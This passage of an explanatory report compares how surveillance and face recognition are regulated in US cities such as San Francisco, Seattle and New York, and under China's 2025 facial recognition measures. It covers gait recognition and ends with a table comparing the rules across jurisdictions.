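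Another kind of ordinance covers more technologies but forbids none of them outright. In San Diego, San Francisco, Seattle and Oakland, elected officials must approve surveillance technology and a policy for its use. Seattle's transport department had to submit its traffic cameras for approval, so these laws can apply to equipment unrelated to policing. They can also cover searching video for people by their clothing, but only if someone notices that a software update has turned an approved video system into a new technology. In 2024 San Francisco's voters weakened their ordinance by letting police try new technology for up to a year before they need an approved policy.

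New York City relies more on disclosure. Since 2020 its police have had to publish policies for their surveillance tools, but the city council doesn't have to approve them. Shops, restaurants and entertainment venues that collect biometric data must put up a sign saying so. Neither rule applies to the transport department's traffic cameras, but a separate city law limits how agencies collect and share identifying information.

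City bans are also easy to get around, because another agency or a private group can run the search. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies for at least five face searches after the city's ban. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans officers had received live alerts from a private network of face recognition cameras, although a city ordinance limited police to searches for particular suspects in violent crimes.

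### China's 2025 rules

China's main rules are the Measures for the Security Management of the Application of Facial Recognition Technology, which the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security issued in March 2025. They took effect on 1 June 2025 and build on the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021.

Organisations must have a specific purpose and a real need for face recognition, and must use it in the way that affects people least. If another method would do the job, face recognition can't be the only way for people to prove their identity. Face data must normally stay inside the device unless the person separately consents or the law provides otherwise. An organisation that stores the face data of 100,000 people must register with the authorities within 30 working days.

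Operators may install face recognition equipment in public places only if it is necessary for public safety. They must also set reasonable limits on the area it covers and put up clear signs. The measures ban the equipment inside hotel rooms, public baths, changing rooms and toilets.

The Personal Information Protection Law applies the same public-security test to any equipment that collects images in public places. Operators may use the images for other purposes only with each person's separate consent. Read literally, the law would prevent a city from installing a video camera just to plan crossings, although the city could use infrared sensors. A city might argue that anonymous totals fall outside the law, which doesn't cover anonymised information.

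The public-security test restricts shops much more than it does the police, because police work is usually for public safety. State bodies don't have to notify people if doing so would hinder their duties. In 2021 the Supreme People's Court told judges that operators aren't liable in civil cases when they use face recognition in public places for public safety and follow state rules. Neither the 2025 measures nor the 2021 law requires a judge's approval before police compare passers-by with a watchlist.

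A further regulation on public-security video systems, in force since April 2025, requires operators to keep footage for at least 30 days. An operator that uses one of these cameras to count pedestrians therefore can't delete the images immediately.

The measures don't cover gait, because they define face recognition by its use of facial data. They also exempt research and the training of algorithms. Gait data that identifies someone should still count as sensitive biometric information under the 2021 law, so police who use Watrix's gait software are subject to that law but not to the specific rules for faces. China has also had a voluntary national standard for the security of gait data since 2022.

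### The three countries compared

The table assumes that the counter deletes its images at once and keeps only totals.

| Jurisdiction | Anonymous counter | Re-identification | Face recognition | Gait recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Data protection law covers the images, not the totals | Personal data; biometric if based on face or body | Police: general laws and force policies. Others: strict biometric rules | Biometric data, as for faces |
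| United States, federal law | No general rule | Police may need a warrant for long tracking | No general rule | No general rule |
| Illinois (companies only) | Not covered | Covered if it scans faces | Written consent | Not covered |
| California (larger businesses only) | Totals not covered | Personal information, with rights to notice and deletion | Biometric information; people can limit its use | Named in the law, as for faces |
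| Washington State | Totals not covered | Agencies: generally a warrant for persistent tracking by face. Businesses: consent if biometric | Agencies: generally a warrant for live use. Businesses: consent | Agencies: not covered by the face law. Businesses: consent |
| San Francisco (city departments) | May need approval, depending on the sensor | Needs approval; banned if based on faces | Banned | Needs approval |
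| China | Totals not covered; cameras in public places must serve public security | Personal information; sensitive if biometric | In public places, only for public safety and with signs | General law on sensitive data, not the 2025 measures |
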